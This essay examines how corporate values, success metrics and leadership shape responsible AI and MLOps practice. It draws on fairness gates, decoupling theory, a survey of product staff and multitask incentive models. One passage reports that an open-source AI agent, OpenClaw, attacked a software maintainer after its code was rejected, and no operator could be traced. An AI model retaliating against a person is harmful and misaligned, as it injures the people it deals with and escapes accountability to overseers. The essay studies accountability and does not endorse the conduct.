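# Corporate values, success incentives and leadership in responsible AI programmes

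## Responsible AI programmes, MLOps and corporate values

A responsible AI programme consists of the people, policies and reviews that a company uses to find and reduce harm from its AI systems. For example, a credit model might turn down people who would have repaid, or a chatbot might give dangerous advice. Most of the daily work on these systems happens in machine learning operations (MLOps), the routine by which a company builds, tests, releases, monitors and withdraws its models. A company practises ethical MLOps when this routine includes checks for harm that can change or stop a release. Many companies publish values that seem to call for such checks but reward their staff for launches, growth and engagement.

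A pipeline, the chain of automated steps that carries a model from data to release, can compute a fairness score, but people must decide which score is acceptable and who may delay a launch. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a pipeline that blocks the release of a heart-disease model if it scores above 0.05 on either of two measures of how differently it treats men and women. Demographic parity difference is the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the model flags as ill. Equalised odds is the larger of two gaps between the sexes, one in the rate of correct alarms and the other in the rate of false alarms. Their first model scored 0.312 on demographic parity and 0.000 on equalised odds, so it failed the first test and passed the second.

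If T is the rate of correct alarms among the ill, F is the rate of false alarms among the healthy, and p is the share of a group recorded as ill, then the model flags a share F + (T − F) × p of that group. If T and F are the same for men and women, the gap of 0.312 can only come from a difference in p, and that difference must be at least 0.312. On these figures, even a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would fail the gate. Whether that is a fault depends on why the recorded rates of illness differ, which neither score shows. The gate blocks accurate models if the men in the data really are ill more often, but it may correct an old bias if doctors have been missing the disease in women.

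Hossain and colleagues adjusted the model until both scores passed, at 0.04 and 0.03, while accuracy fell from 88 to 86 per cent. They chose the limits themselves, with reference to earlier research. They allowed a parity gap of 0.1 in the first audit but only 0.05 at the gate, so a model with a gap of 0.07 would pass the audit and fail at the gate. Someone has to be responsible for the limit, but the usual division of labour does not assign that responsibility to anyone. Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2022), in *MLOps*, drew a standard account of the field from published work, existing tools and eight expert interviews. They list seven roles, from the business stakeholder to the machine learning engineer, none of which is dedicated to addressing harm.

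### The stages and their checks

Textbooks divide the routine differently, but seven stages cover it, beginning with the choice of what to use a model for. This first stage should include an impact assessment, in which people from several jobs ask whom the system might hurt and whether to build it at all. Nunn (2025), in *From Design to Deployment*, wants data scientists, engineers, ethicists and security experts in that discussion. The result of the assessment also determines how much scrutiny the model gets later. O'Reilly's *Governance*, a chapter from a practitioners' guide to MLOps, contrasts a forecast of in-flight meals with a calculation of how much fuel a plane needs. Errors in the fuel calculation are far more dangerous, though even the meal forecast may raise an ethical problem, since meal choices are likely to correlate with religion or gender.

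Staff next check where the data came from, whether the company may use it, and whom it leaves out. Some of these checks can run automatically. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. In one, Azzalini and colleagues search database tables for patterns that tie race or gender to an outcome such as loan approval, so that engineers can deal with those patterns before training. There is little research on the early stages. Most of the 44 studies concern release and monitoring, and hardly any deal with labelling, in which people attach the right answers to the examples.

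During training, the team fits the model to the data and can correct imbalances. Hossain and colleagues weighted each patient in inverse proportion to how common that patient's sex was among people with the same diagnosis, so that men and women counted equally among the ill and equally among the healthy. The other check at this stage is a record of the data, code and settings. Keeping this record is tedious and easy to skip, but without it nobody can later work out why a model behaved as it did.

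A fairness score usually first appears during evaluation. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) describes this stage as when developers test a model against technical, ethical and business requirements together. The ethical part means testing the model on each affected group separately, because an average can hide poor results for some groups. The team can put the results in a model card, a short document on what the model is for, where it fails and how well it works for different people.

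A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Gates vary in strictness. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues describe a design by Butt and colleagues that fails closed, meaning that it stops a model when evidence is missing as well as when evidence is bad. They also describe a design by Eraganeni that adds human approval for high-risk models and lets low-risk models pass with lighter checks.

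Monitoring starts once the model is live. The common automated test looks for drift, a change in the incoming data since training. Hossain and colleagues retrain their model if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, exceeds 0.20 over 30 days. This test does not show whether the model is causing harm, which can be hard to see from inside the system because the true outcome may arrive late or never. A lender, for example, does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Nirujan and colleagues note that in medicine, treatment prompted by a warning may prevent the illness that would have proved the warning right.

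Nirujan and colleagues report a study by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers logged training metrics and system performance but rarely logged fairness measures. Open-source habits may differ from those inside a company, but the finding suggests that teams can adopt these tools without keeping the results.

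The last stage is withdrawal, and it is often missing. In the workflow by Kreuzberger and colleagues, a drop in accuracy triggers retraining, but retraining only makes sense if the model should exist. The closest thing to withdrawal in the review by Nirujan and colleagues is GovernAI, a system that can quarantine or revoke a model that breaches a fairness limit. The ethical check at this stage is a written rule, set in advance, for when the company switches the model off, and a named person who may do it. Every earlier check also needs a limit and an owner, and engineers can rarely establish either without their leaders.

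### From a value to a rule

Companies say what they want from their staff at several levels of detail, and people tend to use the terms for these levels loosely. The table shows one value, fairness, in four forms, using invented wording.

| Form | What it settles | Fairness in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Values statement | What the company says it stands for | "We treat people fairly." |
| AI principle | That the value applies to AI | "Our AI systems must not discriminate unfairly." |
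| Policy | What staff must do | "Every credit model goes through a fairness review before release." |
| Norm of responsible use | What is allowed, up to what limit, and who decides exceptions | "Among past borrowers who repaid, the shares of men and women whom the model would have approved may differ by at most three percentage points. Only the chief risk officer may grant an exception, in writing." |

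A team could honour the first three and still release almost any model. Even the policy requires only that a review take place, whatever the reviewer finds. Nirujan and colleagues call this the "Policy-to-Code Gap", because developers cannot tell from a principle such as fairness what to build, which metric to watch or what result should trigger action. The interview study *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) recommends that organisations close the gap by first defining what they mean by fairness, then turning the definition into measurable requirements, and only then choosing metrics for testing a model. Hossain and colleagues show that this order matters because a team that starts with a metric has already committed itself to a particular view of fairness.

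A threshold in the code is not a norm until colleagues have agreed who may change it. Without that agreement, an engineer can change it in an afternoon.

Vagueness can also have advantages. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study based on 26 interviews with practitioners, points to earlier work by Bamberger and Mulligan on corporate privacy. Broadly worded law left firms to work out the details, which gave their privacy professionals autonomy and power. The ambiguity helped because firms had specialists whose judgement they relied on. Where nobody has that standing, a vague principle probably leaves the decision with whoever is responsible for the launch date.

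### Success metrics

A success metric is a number by which a company judges a team or a person, such as revenue, active users or launches. Senior managers usually set the first metrics, and each level below turns them into its own. For example, if executives promise investors growth, a division might get a revenue target and one of its product teams a target for active users, while a data scientist on that team trains a model to predict what people will click. At each step, someone replaces a broad aim with something easier to count. Fairness can be missing from the last step even if nobody decided against it.

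The standard MLOps workflow follows the same pattern. Kreuzberger and colleagues describe a process in which the business stakeholder sets the goal and presents the return on investment, the data scientist turns the goal into a machine learning problem, and training stops once the performance metrics look good. O'Reilly's chapter advises teams to record their key performance indicators at the start and recommends tools that keep tracking the live model against them, so these early choices can determine how the model is judged for as long as it runs.

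Harm is hard to fit into this approach. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found that the results of ethics work were hard to quantify in firms that manage by metrics. Tying bonuses to the same metrics shifts effort further towards whatever the company measures. Companies can also measure other things. The O'Reilly chapter suggests separate targets for governance and describes how GE Aviation gave employees points, and eventually exclusive laptop stickers, for documenting their datasets.

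### Decoupling

Sociologists named the gap between what organisations declare and what they do long before anyone wrote an AI principle. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations survive by looking proper to outsiders as well as by working efficiently, so they adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that outsiders expect. Those structures often interfere with the work, and close inspection would document the conflict. Managers therefore inspect lightly, keep the goals vague and leave professionals to sort things out among themselves. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting separation between formal structure and daily activity decoupling, and gave these examples: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." They did not consider this fraud, since in their account most people inside such an organisation act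 in good faith and decoupling depends on their doing so.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between the formal rule and what staff do, such as when a policy requires a fairness review but the team ships without one. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what staff do and the intended result. For example, reviewers may assess every model and complete every form, yet applicants fare no better. Bromley and Powell argued that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, while means–ends decoupling had become more common and more consequential. Means–ends decoupling also places a greater burden on organisations, because they keep adding structures and reforms to monitor activities whose effect nobody can see.

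Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely candidate for means–ends decoupling, partly because its outcomes are hard to measure and partly because advocates inside the firm often push for it. An auditor who counts completed reviews will catch a team that skipped one, but has to look at what happened to the applicants to find out whether the reviews do any good.

Companies adopted AI principles under the kind of outside pressure that Meyer and Rowan had described. The Partnership on AI, founded by large technology companies, published its tenets in 2016. A scandal followed over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data, and members of the US Congress questioned technology executives at hearings. The *Financial Times* summed up 2018 as the year of the "techlash". In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*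 (2020), Fjeld, a Harvard researcher, recalled that in early 2018 it felt as if she heard of "a new set of AI principles every other day". *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent sets; Jobin and colleagues had counted 84 in 2019. Companies also hired responsible AI staff to find and reduce harm from their AI. Some were social scientists and some were engineers, and researchers have since called them "ethics owners" or "ethics entrepreneurs". Critics soon accused the companies of ethics washing, which means appearing to do ethical work for the sake of reputation without changing products or decisions. Rakova and colleagues note that corporate privacy and diversity programmes had developed in the same order, starting with principles, then adding dedicated jobs, then facing urgent questions about results.

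### An invented lender

A fictitious consumer lender lists two values on its website, "fair treatment" and "speed". Its executives have promised to expand lending by 20 per cent this year. To meet that promise, the head of consumer loans has set a monthly target for new loans, and the data science team has built a model to reach the target by approving more applicants without more defaults. Bonuses at all three levels depend on loan growth.

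The lender's new credit model is ready for release, and the quarter ends in three weeks. In tests the model approves 12 per cent more applicants than the old one, with no rise in expected defaults. A member of the responsible AI staff has carried out the fairness review that company policy requires. Among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have approved 91 per cent of the men and 84 per cent of the women. The lender has no norm like the one in the table above, under which a seven-point gap would stop the release. It has a principle against unfair discrimination, but nobody has said how large a gap is too large, or whether the reviewer may hold the model back.

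## The view that leaders must set direction and agree norms

According to one view of responsible AI programmes, the fictitious lender's executives are accountable for leaving their reviewer without a rule. The argument is that better tools and more conscientious staff will not help much until the executives set a limit and say who may hold up a launch, because nobody below them can make those decisions for the whole company.

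Supporters of this view argue that words such as "fair" and "safe" do not specify what teams must do. Without further direction, some teams will guess what the words require, some will assume that another team is responsible, and some will do nothing. A clear mandate from leaders should prevent this and protect the person who has to say that a model is not ready.

### Why "fair" does not settle a case

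Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the lender for car loans, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. The lender's model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, regardless of sex. It therefore approves 760 men and 620 women. About 5 per cent of the approved men and 13 per cent of the approved women will default.

A product team that wants equal chances for creditworthy applicants would release this model as it stands. A marketing team that wants equal approval rates would object that the model approves 76 per cent of men and 62 per cent of women, and would try to approve more women. A risk team that wants approved men and women to default at the same rate would try to approve fewer women. All three teams can be sincere, and more measurement will not settle their disagreement because they already agree on the figures. The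 conflict would disappear if men and women repaid at the same rate, but the teams cannot control that.

*Getting Fairness Right* (2020) concludes that many fairness metrics are mutually exclusive, so the people with a stake in a system have to say which kind of fairness they want. If nobody chooses for the whole company, each team may choose its own. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), a paper on systems that recommend films or products, warns that teams in a large corporation could then build competing definitions of fairness into their work.

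Many teams seem not to choose a definition. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, only a few participants reported explicit fairness metrics. About half of the rest had few or no such metrics, and the others used ordinary performance measures instead. Early- and mid-career participants also reported little management involvement. Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric here. The car-loan model is right about 88 per cent of the men and 86 per cent of the women, so a team that checked only accuracy would see almost no difference to discuss.

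*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) recommends a remedy called the Fairness Position Statement, in which a project team explains in plain language which formal definition of fairness it has chosen and why. The team then publishes the statement for the people affected. This comes close to a norm of responsible use. But because each project team writes its own statement, the lender's three teams could publish three incompatible ones, and someone with authority over all three teams would still have to choose between them.

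People who share a goal can still disagree about what responsible action requires. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) found this in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, which draws on interviews with 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in settings that ranged from law enforcement to support for survivors. They were all committed to ending exploitation, but an investigator may look mainly for evidence that will stand up in court, while a support worker may put the victim's safety first.

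The data in this field do not settle the matter either, because the features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Whether to flag such an advertisement depends on how one weighs missing a victim against intruding on someone who did not need rescue. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common such disagreements are, but they show that people with goodwill can fail to agree on a rule even where profit is not the main obstacle.

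In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account, people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and users, and organisations need ways for the knowledge of affected communities to reach designers. They do not conclude that a leader should simply issue the rule. On their account, a limit that executives fix once and never revisit will fit some cases badly. The leadership view can accommodate this only if leaders reopen a norm when staff bring them a case it does not fit.

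### Diffused responsibility

People may also leave a problem alone because they believe someone else is dealing with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the best-known experiments, reported in 1968, Darley and Latané found that people were slower to help in an emergency when they thought others had heard it too. In a company with a responsible AI team, a legal department and a compliance office, everyone can assume that someone else is handling a problem.

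*Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them in the technology industry. Product managers help decide what a team builds and when it ships. The interviewees did not see themselves as the gatekeepers of ethical decisions, though engineers and designers in earlier research had described product managers that way. When the researchers asked one interviewee about his employer's AI principles, he looked them up on Google. Many assumed that ethics or compliance teams were handling ethical issues, and when a concern did reach them, they often left the decision to more senior managers. An engineer may therefore be relying on a product manager who is relying on someone else.

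Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, doubt that leaders can always ensure accountability by naming an owner for each decision. They argue that in some arrangements nobody is in a position to answer for the result, however hard people try. Earlier writers had described a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that none of them answers for the result, but had mostly thought better standards and audits could solve it. Nguyen and colleagues apply their argument to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After the maintainer of a software project rejected code from one OpenClaw agent, the agent attacked the maintainer, and nobody could identify the person who operated it.

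A company that releases its own model is better placed than that maintainer, because its executives can change who decides what. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement may make accountability possible. They also cite research on organisations that benefit from having nobody answerable. Executives with that interest may leave the owner's name blank, or name someone who has no power to stop a release and would mostly be there to take the blame. The leadership view therefore works only if the named owner has authority.

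A mandate should also make it safer to speak up. If a seven-point gap exceeds a written limit, an employee who reports it is applying the company's rule rather than setting a personal opinion against a colleague's launch date. Survey results from Smith and colleagues fit this reasoning. Respondents who said that expectations about responsibility were unclear were significantly more likely to feel uncomfortable raising issues.

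General encouragement from a manager may not be enough to ease discomfort about raising issues. In the same survey, people whose supervisors encouraged them to think about responsible use also felt more comfortable offering suggestions (a correlation of 0.56). But encouragement had almost no correlation (−0.02) with discomfort about raising issues. Perhaps it is easier to propose an improvement than to report a problem. Or the answers may just be noisy, since comfort with making suggestions was also almost uncorrelated with discomfort about raising issues, and one would expect a negative correlation.

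### The "hodgepodge" of 2022

An older study shows how leaders can set direction badly. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people at 10 organisations who had to ship AI products while upholding responsible AI values. The interviews took place between April and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Staff had started the ethics work in some of these organisations, and management had started it in others.

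Where staff had started the responsible AI work, a few volunteers did most of it. One programme manager called them "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could choose the values that mattered for their own product, but they did the work on top of their jobs and often without official recognition. One product manager in the energy sector took it on because a compliance requirement was coming and no colleague wanted the extra work. Two interviewees said they had given up their responsible AI duties because they constantly had to balance these duties with their jobs.

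Where management had started the responsible AI work, it had official backing, and teams spent considerable time on established values such as privacy. But teams also had less say: management tended to pick the values that served the core business, and some engineers received them as finished instructions shortly before release. One engineer at a large technology company said the discussions had probably happened "above my pay grade". Some companies had set up central advisory teams, but product teams did not always know whom to contact. The manager of one such programme called the situation "hodgepodge". Some teams arrived with a list of possible harms, some came only because they had to, and others were looking for help without knowing the programme existed.

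Teams handled conflicts between values poorly under both arrangements. Correcting an unfair model often requires more demographic data, and one programme manager said that teams frequently fail to notice the privacy problem this creates. Developers of a street-lighting model wanted to prioritise high-crime areas for safety. Their client, who cared more about efficiency, replied that vandals would only break the lights again and that repairs would pile up. The request went into the backlog and the developers stopped pursuing it. At a non-profit institute, about half of a data scientist's colleagues wanted one set of values for every product, and the other half vehemently opposed it.

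A volunteer has no authority to settle such disputes. A list of approved values does not settle them either, because a team with both fairness and privacy on its list still has to decide which should give way. The study therefore supports the leadership view only if setting direction includes ranking values, or at least naming the person who will rank them in a given case.

Varanasi and Goyal recommend a "middle-out" approach. Management would turn the volunteers' methods into standard practice and spread the work more evenly, while teams would keep some freedom to choose the values that apply to their product. They found no organisation that worked this way, so the proposal remains untested. Companies have since become more organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers, describes the spread of internal policies that give staff clearer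 mandates, but more than 100 of those papers still report guidance or tools too abstract to apply.

### The survey of product staff

The best numbers for the leadership view come from the survey by Smith and colleagues, who presented a revised version at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They recruited 303 people in product roles through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half were product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Just over half lived in the United States and about a quarter in the United Kingdom.

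The researchers asked respondents which challenges they or their teams had faced in using generative AI responsibly. The most common answer, given by 76.57 per cent, was a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. Lack of resources or tools came next at 46.20 per cent, followed by lack of training at 39.27 per cent and lack of incentives at 36.96 per cent.

The first figure is about what responsible use means, not who is responsible. A separate answer about unclear expectations or relevance to the respondent's own role comes closer to the question of who is responsible, but only 17.16 per cent chose it. The survey therefore supports the claim that the words are vague more than the claim that each team leaves the work to another, for which the interviews are better evidence. The shares who reported unclear responsibility (76.57 per cent) and who ticked "None" (27.39 per cent) also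 add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 12 people must have ticked both, unless one of the figures is wrong.

Respondents also reported what they did in practice: 46.9 per cent took privacy measures, the most familiar kind of action, and 14.2 per cent did adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Smith and colleagues examined how eight such practices related to four conditions at the respondent's organisation: leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI, responsible AI principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives for responsible use. Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each positively associated with all eight practices, and incentives with six.

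The researchers measured these associations as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. If 5 people in 100 carry out a test, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio of 14.44 raises the odds to 0.76. This corresponds to a rate of about 43 per cent (0.76 divided by 1.76), which is 8.6 times the starting rate. The abstract of the revised version presents a ratio of 14.44 as if it meant fourteen times more likely. The table uses hypothetical starting rates and three ratios from the study to show how much the result depends on the starting rate.

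| Rate without the condition | Rate with an odds ratio of 2.38 | Rate with an odds ratio of 4.14 | Rate with an odds ratio of 14.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 18% | 43% |
| 20% | 37% | 51% | 78% |
| 40% | 61% | 73% | 91% |

From a starting rate of 40 per cent, an odds ratio of 14.44 only slightly more than doubles the rate. The same caution applies to the figures for leadership. In the 2025 version, Smith and colleagues reported that when leaders expressed commitment, having responsible AI specialists to work with was 3.72 "times more likely" and steps such as bias testing were 2.38 "times more likely". The team's summary for the World Economic Forum (2025) rounds the second figure to 2.4 and uses the same wording. If these are also odds ratios, as the method suggests, the real differences in rates are smaller than that wording implies.

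Large odds ratios for rare practices can also depend on very few people. Forty-three respondents, or 14.2 per cent, reported adversarial testing. Suppose 150 respondents had a policy, including 39 of the 43 testers, and 153 did not. The odds ratio would be about 13. If two of those 39 had answered that they had no policy, it would drop to about 8.

None of these associations shows that leadership causes better practice. Smith and colleagues surveyed people once, and each respondent reported both the conditions and the practices. Strict regulation, for example, might lead a bank to have both committed leaders and regular audits. Differences in awareness could also produce a link. The interviewee who had to look up his employer's principles could easily have answered "I don't know" in a survey, whereas a colleague who ran audits would probably have known about the principles. Principles and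 audits would then be correlated in the survey even if the principles had changed nothing.

The practices were often modest. The survey covered the use of generative AI at work, which includes drafting emails as well as building products, and Smith and colleagues note that considering privacy can be as simple as reading a model's terms of service. When they asked every interviewee for specific actions, nearly all the answers described small checks, such as verifying links from a chatbot or keeping private data out of it, rather than anything like delaying a product. These habits are useful, but a release gate requires someone to stop a launch, and the study offers little evidence that committed leaders make that more likely. Google, which has an interest in how companies adopt generative AI, funded the research.

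### Policies and incentives

Clear incentives had weaker links than policies to most of the practices. Supporters of the leadership view can take this as a sign that direction matters more than rewards. People cannot respond to an incentive for responsible use until they know what counts as responsible, and a policy can define that. Policies were also positively associated with privacy and transparency measures, while the links between incentives and these measures were too weak to be statistically significant (odds ratio 1.55 for each). An individual can take such measures with little effort, so perhaps knowing that the company expects them is enough.

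People who put rewards first can point to resource-intensive practices such as audits, for which incentives had their highest ratio, 4.14, compared with 2.20 for policies. Audits need staff, time and agreement from several teams, demands that a manager under pressure to ship will try to avoid. Only 19 per cent of respondents, about 58 people, reported clear incentives, so the estimates for incentives are probably rough and could be too high or too low.

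The survey also cannot compare leaders' direction with rewards for launches and growth, which are the rewards that matter most to the dispute. Smith and colleagues asked whether an organisation had clear incentives for responsible use, but not how much of a respondent's pay or promotion depended on these other goals. Two companies could have the same AI policy and no bonus for responsible use, and they would look identical on all four conditions even if only one paid its managers for speed. Business pressures such as speed to market did score 3.65 out of 5 as a challenge, compared with 2.59 for the fear of being labelled a troublemaker.

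One of the product managers doubted that direction and rewards were separate. He wanted management to say that responsible AI was important, but he also expected his colleagues to keep watching their performance targets for growth and speed. He said of his managers, "They have to say this is how you'll be measured as an employee."

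## The view that rewards outweigh stated values

People who think rewards outweigh stated values would believe this product manager. In their view, employees learn what a company wants by watching whom it pays, promotes and dismisses. If a principle against unfair discrimination conflicts with a launch target, they expect that employees will usually choose the target, however clearly executives have worded the principle, because only the target affects anyone's career.

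The management scholar Steven Kerr made the classic version of this argument in 1975, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was an insurer that wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but the customers who complain are usually those who were paid too little. The company also tracked the percentage of claims that staff paid within two days, so an employee who wrote to ask which operation a surgeon had performed would lower that figure. The informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" soon became familiar to new employees.

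Nobody at the insurer had decided that accuracy was unimportant. Kerr advised managers who complain about unmotivated staff to look first at what they are rewarding. By rewards he meant more than bonuses. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later accounting research for reducing his idea of a reward system to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways a company can influence behaviour. An engineer with no launch bonus may still notice that people who launch things get promoted.

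In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and can have good reasons for rewarding only one while hoping for the other. For example, a lender needs to make loans, and if its engineers already care about fair treatment, it could pay for speed and rely on their consciences for fairness. Whether that works depends on how large the reward is compared with how much they care.

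### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and staff would respond to bonuses. They answered that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one affects the others. They cited the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

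In a simple version of the model, a worker spends *s* hours on shipping and *c* hours on checking for harm. Her employer can measure shipping, at least roughly, but cannot measure checking, so it pays her a fixed sum plus a bonus *b* for each hour of shipping. How tired she gets depends only on the total hours, *s* + *c*. Moving an hour from checking to shipping therefore earns her *b* more without tiring her more. With any bonus above zero, she does best by spending all her hours on shipping.

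Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage are content to work up to some limit, and within that limit will divide their time as the employer asks. They prove that if an unmeasured task is essential, meaning the work is worthless to the employer without it, the best contract contains no bonus. This holds even for a worker who does not mind an uncertain income.

A credit model that nobody has checked for fairness can still make money for a lender, perhaps for years. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out which incentives are best for the employer and worker together, so they count harm to rejected applicants only if it eventually hurts the employer or the worker. A lender that expects no lawsuits, fines or lost customers may therefore benefit from offering a large bonus for shipping models.

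The conflict also depends on the tasks competing for the worker's effort. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus on the measured task becomes more attractive if the two tasks make each other easier. Some MLOps checks may work this way. An engineer who records her data and settings can find her own bugs faster, so a reward for shipping may encourage her to keep records. A manual fairness review in the week before a launch only takes time away from the launch. Companies can therefore reduce the conflict somewhat by building checks that also help engineers with their other work.

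### The lender's engineer

Suppose an engineer at the fictitious lender has 40 hours to divide between shipping a credit model and checking it for harm. Unlike the worker in the simple model, she cares about the applicants. She values another hour of checks at 10 minus 0.5 times the hours she has already spent on them. The first hour is worth about 10 to her because it may reveal something serious, but after 16 hours another hour is worth only 2.

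The lender pays her a bonus worth *b* for every hour of shipping. She keeps checking until another hour of checks is worth as much to her as the bonus she gives up. She spends *h* hours on checks, where 10 − 0.5*h* = *b*, so *h* = 20 − 2*b*.

| Bonus per hour of shipping | Hours of checks | Hours of shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 8 | 4 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 |

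Her values are the same in every row. With a bonus of 2, she looks conscientious, and Boettger and Greer's defence of mixed rewards seems reasonable. With a bonus of 10, a manager might conclude that she does not care about fairness and send her on an ethics course.

The course might help. If it raises the value she places on every hour of checks by 2, she would check for 8 hours instead of 4 when the bonus is 8. But if the lender also raises the bonus to 10, she goes back to 4. Values and rewards both count in this example, and either can offset the other. Whether rewards outweigh values therefore depends on how large each is in real companies, and a model cannot show that.

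### Four remedies

Suppose a proper review of the credit model takes 12 hours. The simplest remedy is to cut the engineer's bonus from 8 to 4. The lender then loses 8 hours of shipping, and perhaps more, since people may work less hard for a smaller bonus. The cut would also have to apply to the engineer's managers. If the head of consumer loans still has a monthly target, he can pressure her to hurry even without the bonus, and an engineer who fears a bad appraisal has much the same reason to hurry as one who wants a bonus.

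The lender could instead keep the bonus at 8 and pay her 4 for each hour of checks. Only the difference between the two rates affects her choice, so she would again check for 12 hours. Some psychologists have found that paying people for a task can reduce their own interest in it. If the payment lowered the value she places on each hour of checks by 2, she would check for 8 hours instead of 12.

A bigger problem is that the lender can see whether she signs a checklist but not how carefully she checks. Suppose it pays her for 12 checklists, each meant to record an hour's work, and she can fill one in within a minute without looking at the model. The payment doesn't affect her choice between real checks and shipping, because she gets it either way. She signs 12 checklists but does about 4 hours of real checks, so the lender has paid for policy–practice decoupling.

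Spot checks can help. By the twelfth hour, a real check is worth 4 to her and shipping pays 8, so she gains about 4 by faking the check. If the lender re-examines one checklist in four, the penalty for an empty one must exceed 16, or two hours' bonus, to deter her from faking. But spot checks only work if someone can tell a careful review from a careless one, and if that were easy, the lender could have rewarded careful reviews in the first place.

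Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves suggest separating the jobs. In their model, an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. The lender could pay one engineer a bonus of 8 for shipping and hire a reviewer on a fixed salary. A reviewer with the same values as the engineer would do 20 hours of checks without a bonus.

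Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that employers cannot always divide tasks this way, since a worker may still be able to trade attention to detail for speed. An engineer who chooses training data in a hurry can create a problem that a reviewer finds only weeks later, if at all. Their model also leaves out power, because each worker's effort contributes directly to the employer's profit and a colleague cannot cancel that contribution by ignoring it. A reviewer's work is useful only if somebody acts on it, and her colleague loses money when that happens. The fictitious lender already has a separate reviewer, but she lacks the power to make anyone act on her work.

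A required minimum avoids some of these difficulties. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules as substitutes for rewards and expect employers to use more rules where performance is hard to measure. They note that an office can enforce a ban on personal telephone calls more easily than a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. Similarly, a lender can enforce "no release without the reviewer's signature" more easily than "take reasonable care".

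The bonus still affects how much the engineer would gain from an exception to such a rule. If the lender requires 12 hours of real checks and pays a bonus of 4, she would gain nothing from an exception, because she would do the 12 hours anyway. She would gain 16 with a bonus of 8 and 36 with a bonus of 10. A company that combines a strict release gate with large rewards for launching should therefore expect frequent requests for exceptions, and the person who grants them should not share in those rewards.

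### The dispute over goals and misconduct

The lender's engineer only neglects her checks, but some researchers argue that demanding targets also make people cheat. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had spent decades studying how people perform better with specific, challenging goals than when told to do their best. In 2009, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that the same goals have serious and predictable side effects, and that managers should use them as carefully as doctors use prescription drugs.

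Part of their evidence concerns what people neglect when they are given specific goals. In an experiment by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph supposedly written for a brochure about their business college. Students who were trying to do their best were more likely to correct both the grammar and some blatant content errors than students with a specific goal to correct one or the other. Gilliland and Landis gave people quantity and quality goals for a stock-picking task. When both goals were difficult, participants sacrificed quality.

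The evidence on cheating was thinner. In an anagram experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2002), participants with goals were more likely to misreport their results than those trying to do their best. Misreporting was most common among people who had narrowly missed their goal. Ordóñez and colleagues added company stories, such as that of Sears, which in the early 1990s gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. The chairman later admitted that the goals had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur".

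Locke and Latham replied the same year that their critics had relied on anecdotes. CBS News quoted them advising the critics to "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". Locke and Latham accepted the anagram result but asked whether it was typical. In their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues conceded that it was not and said that this was their point. Most experiments on goals could not have found cheating because they had given participants no opportunity to cheat.

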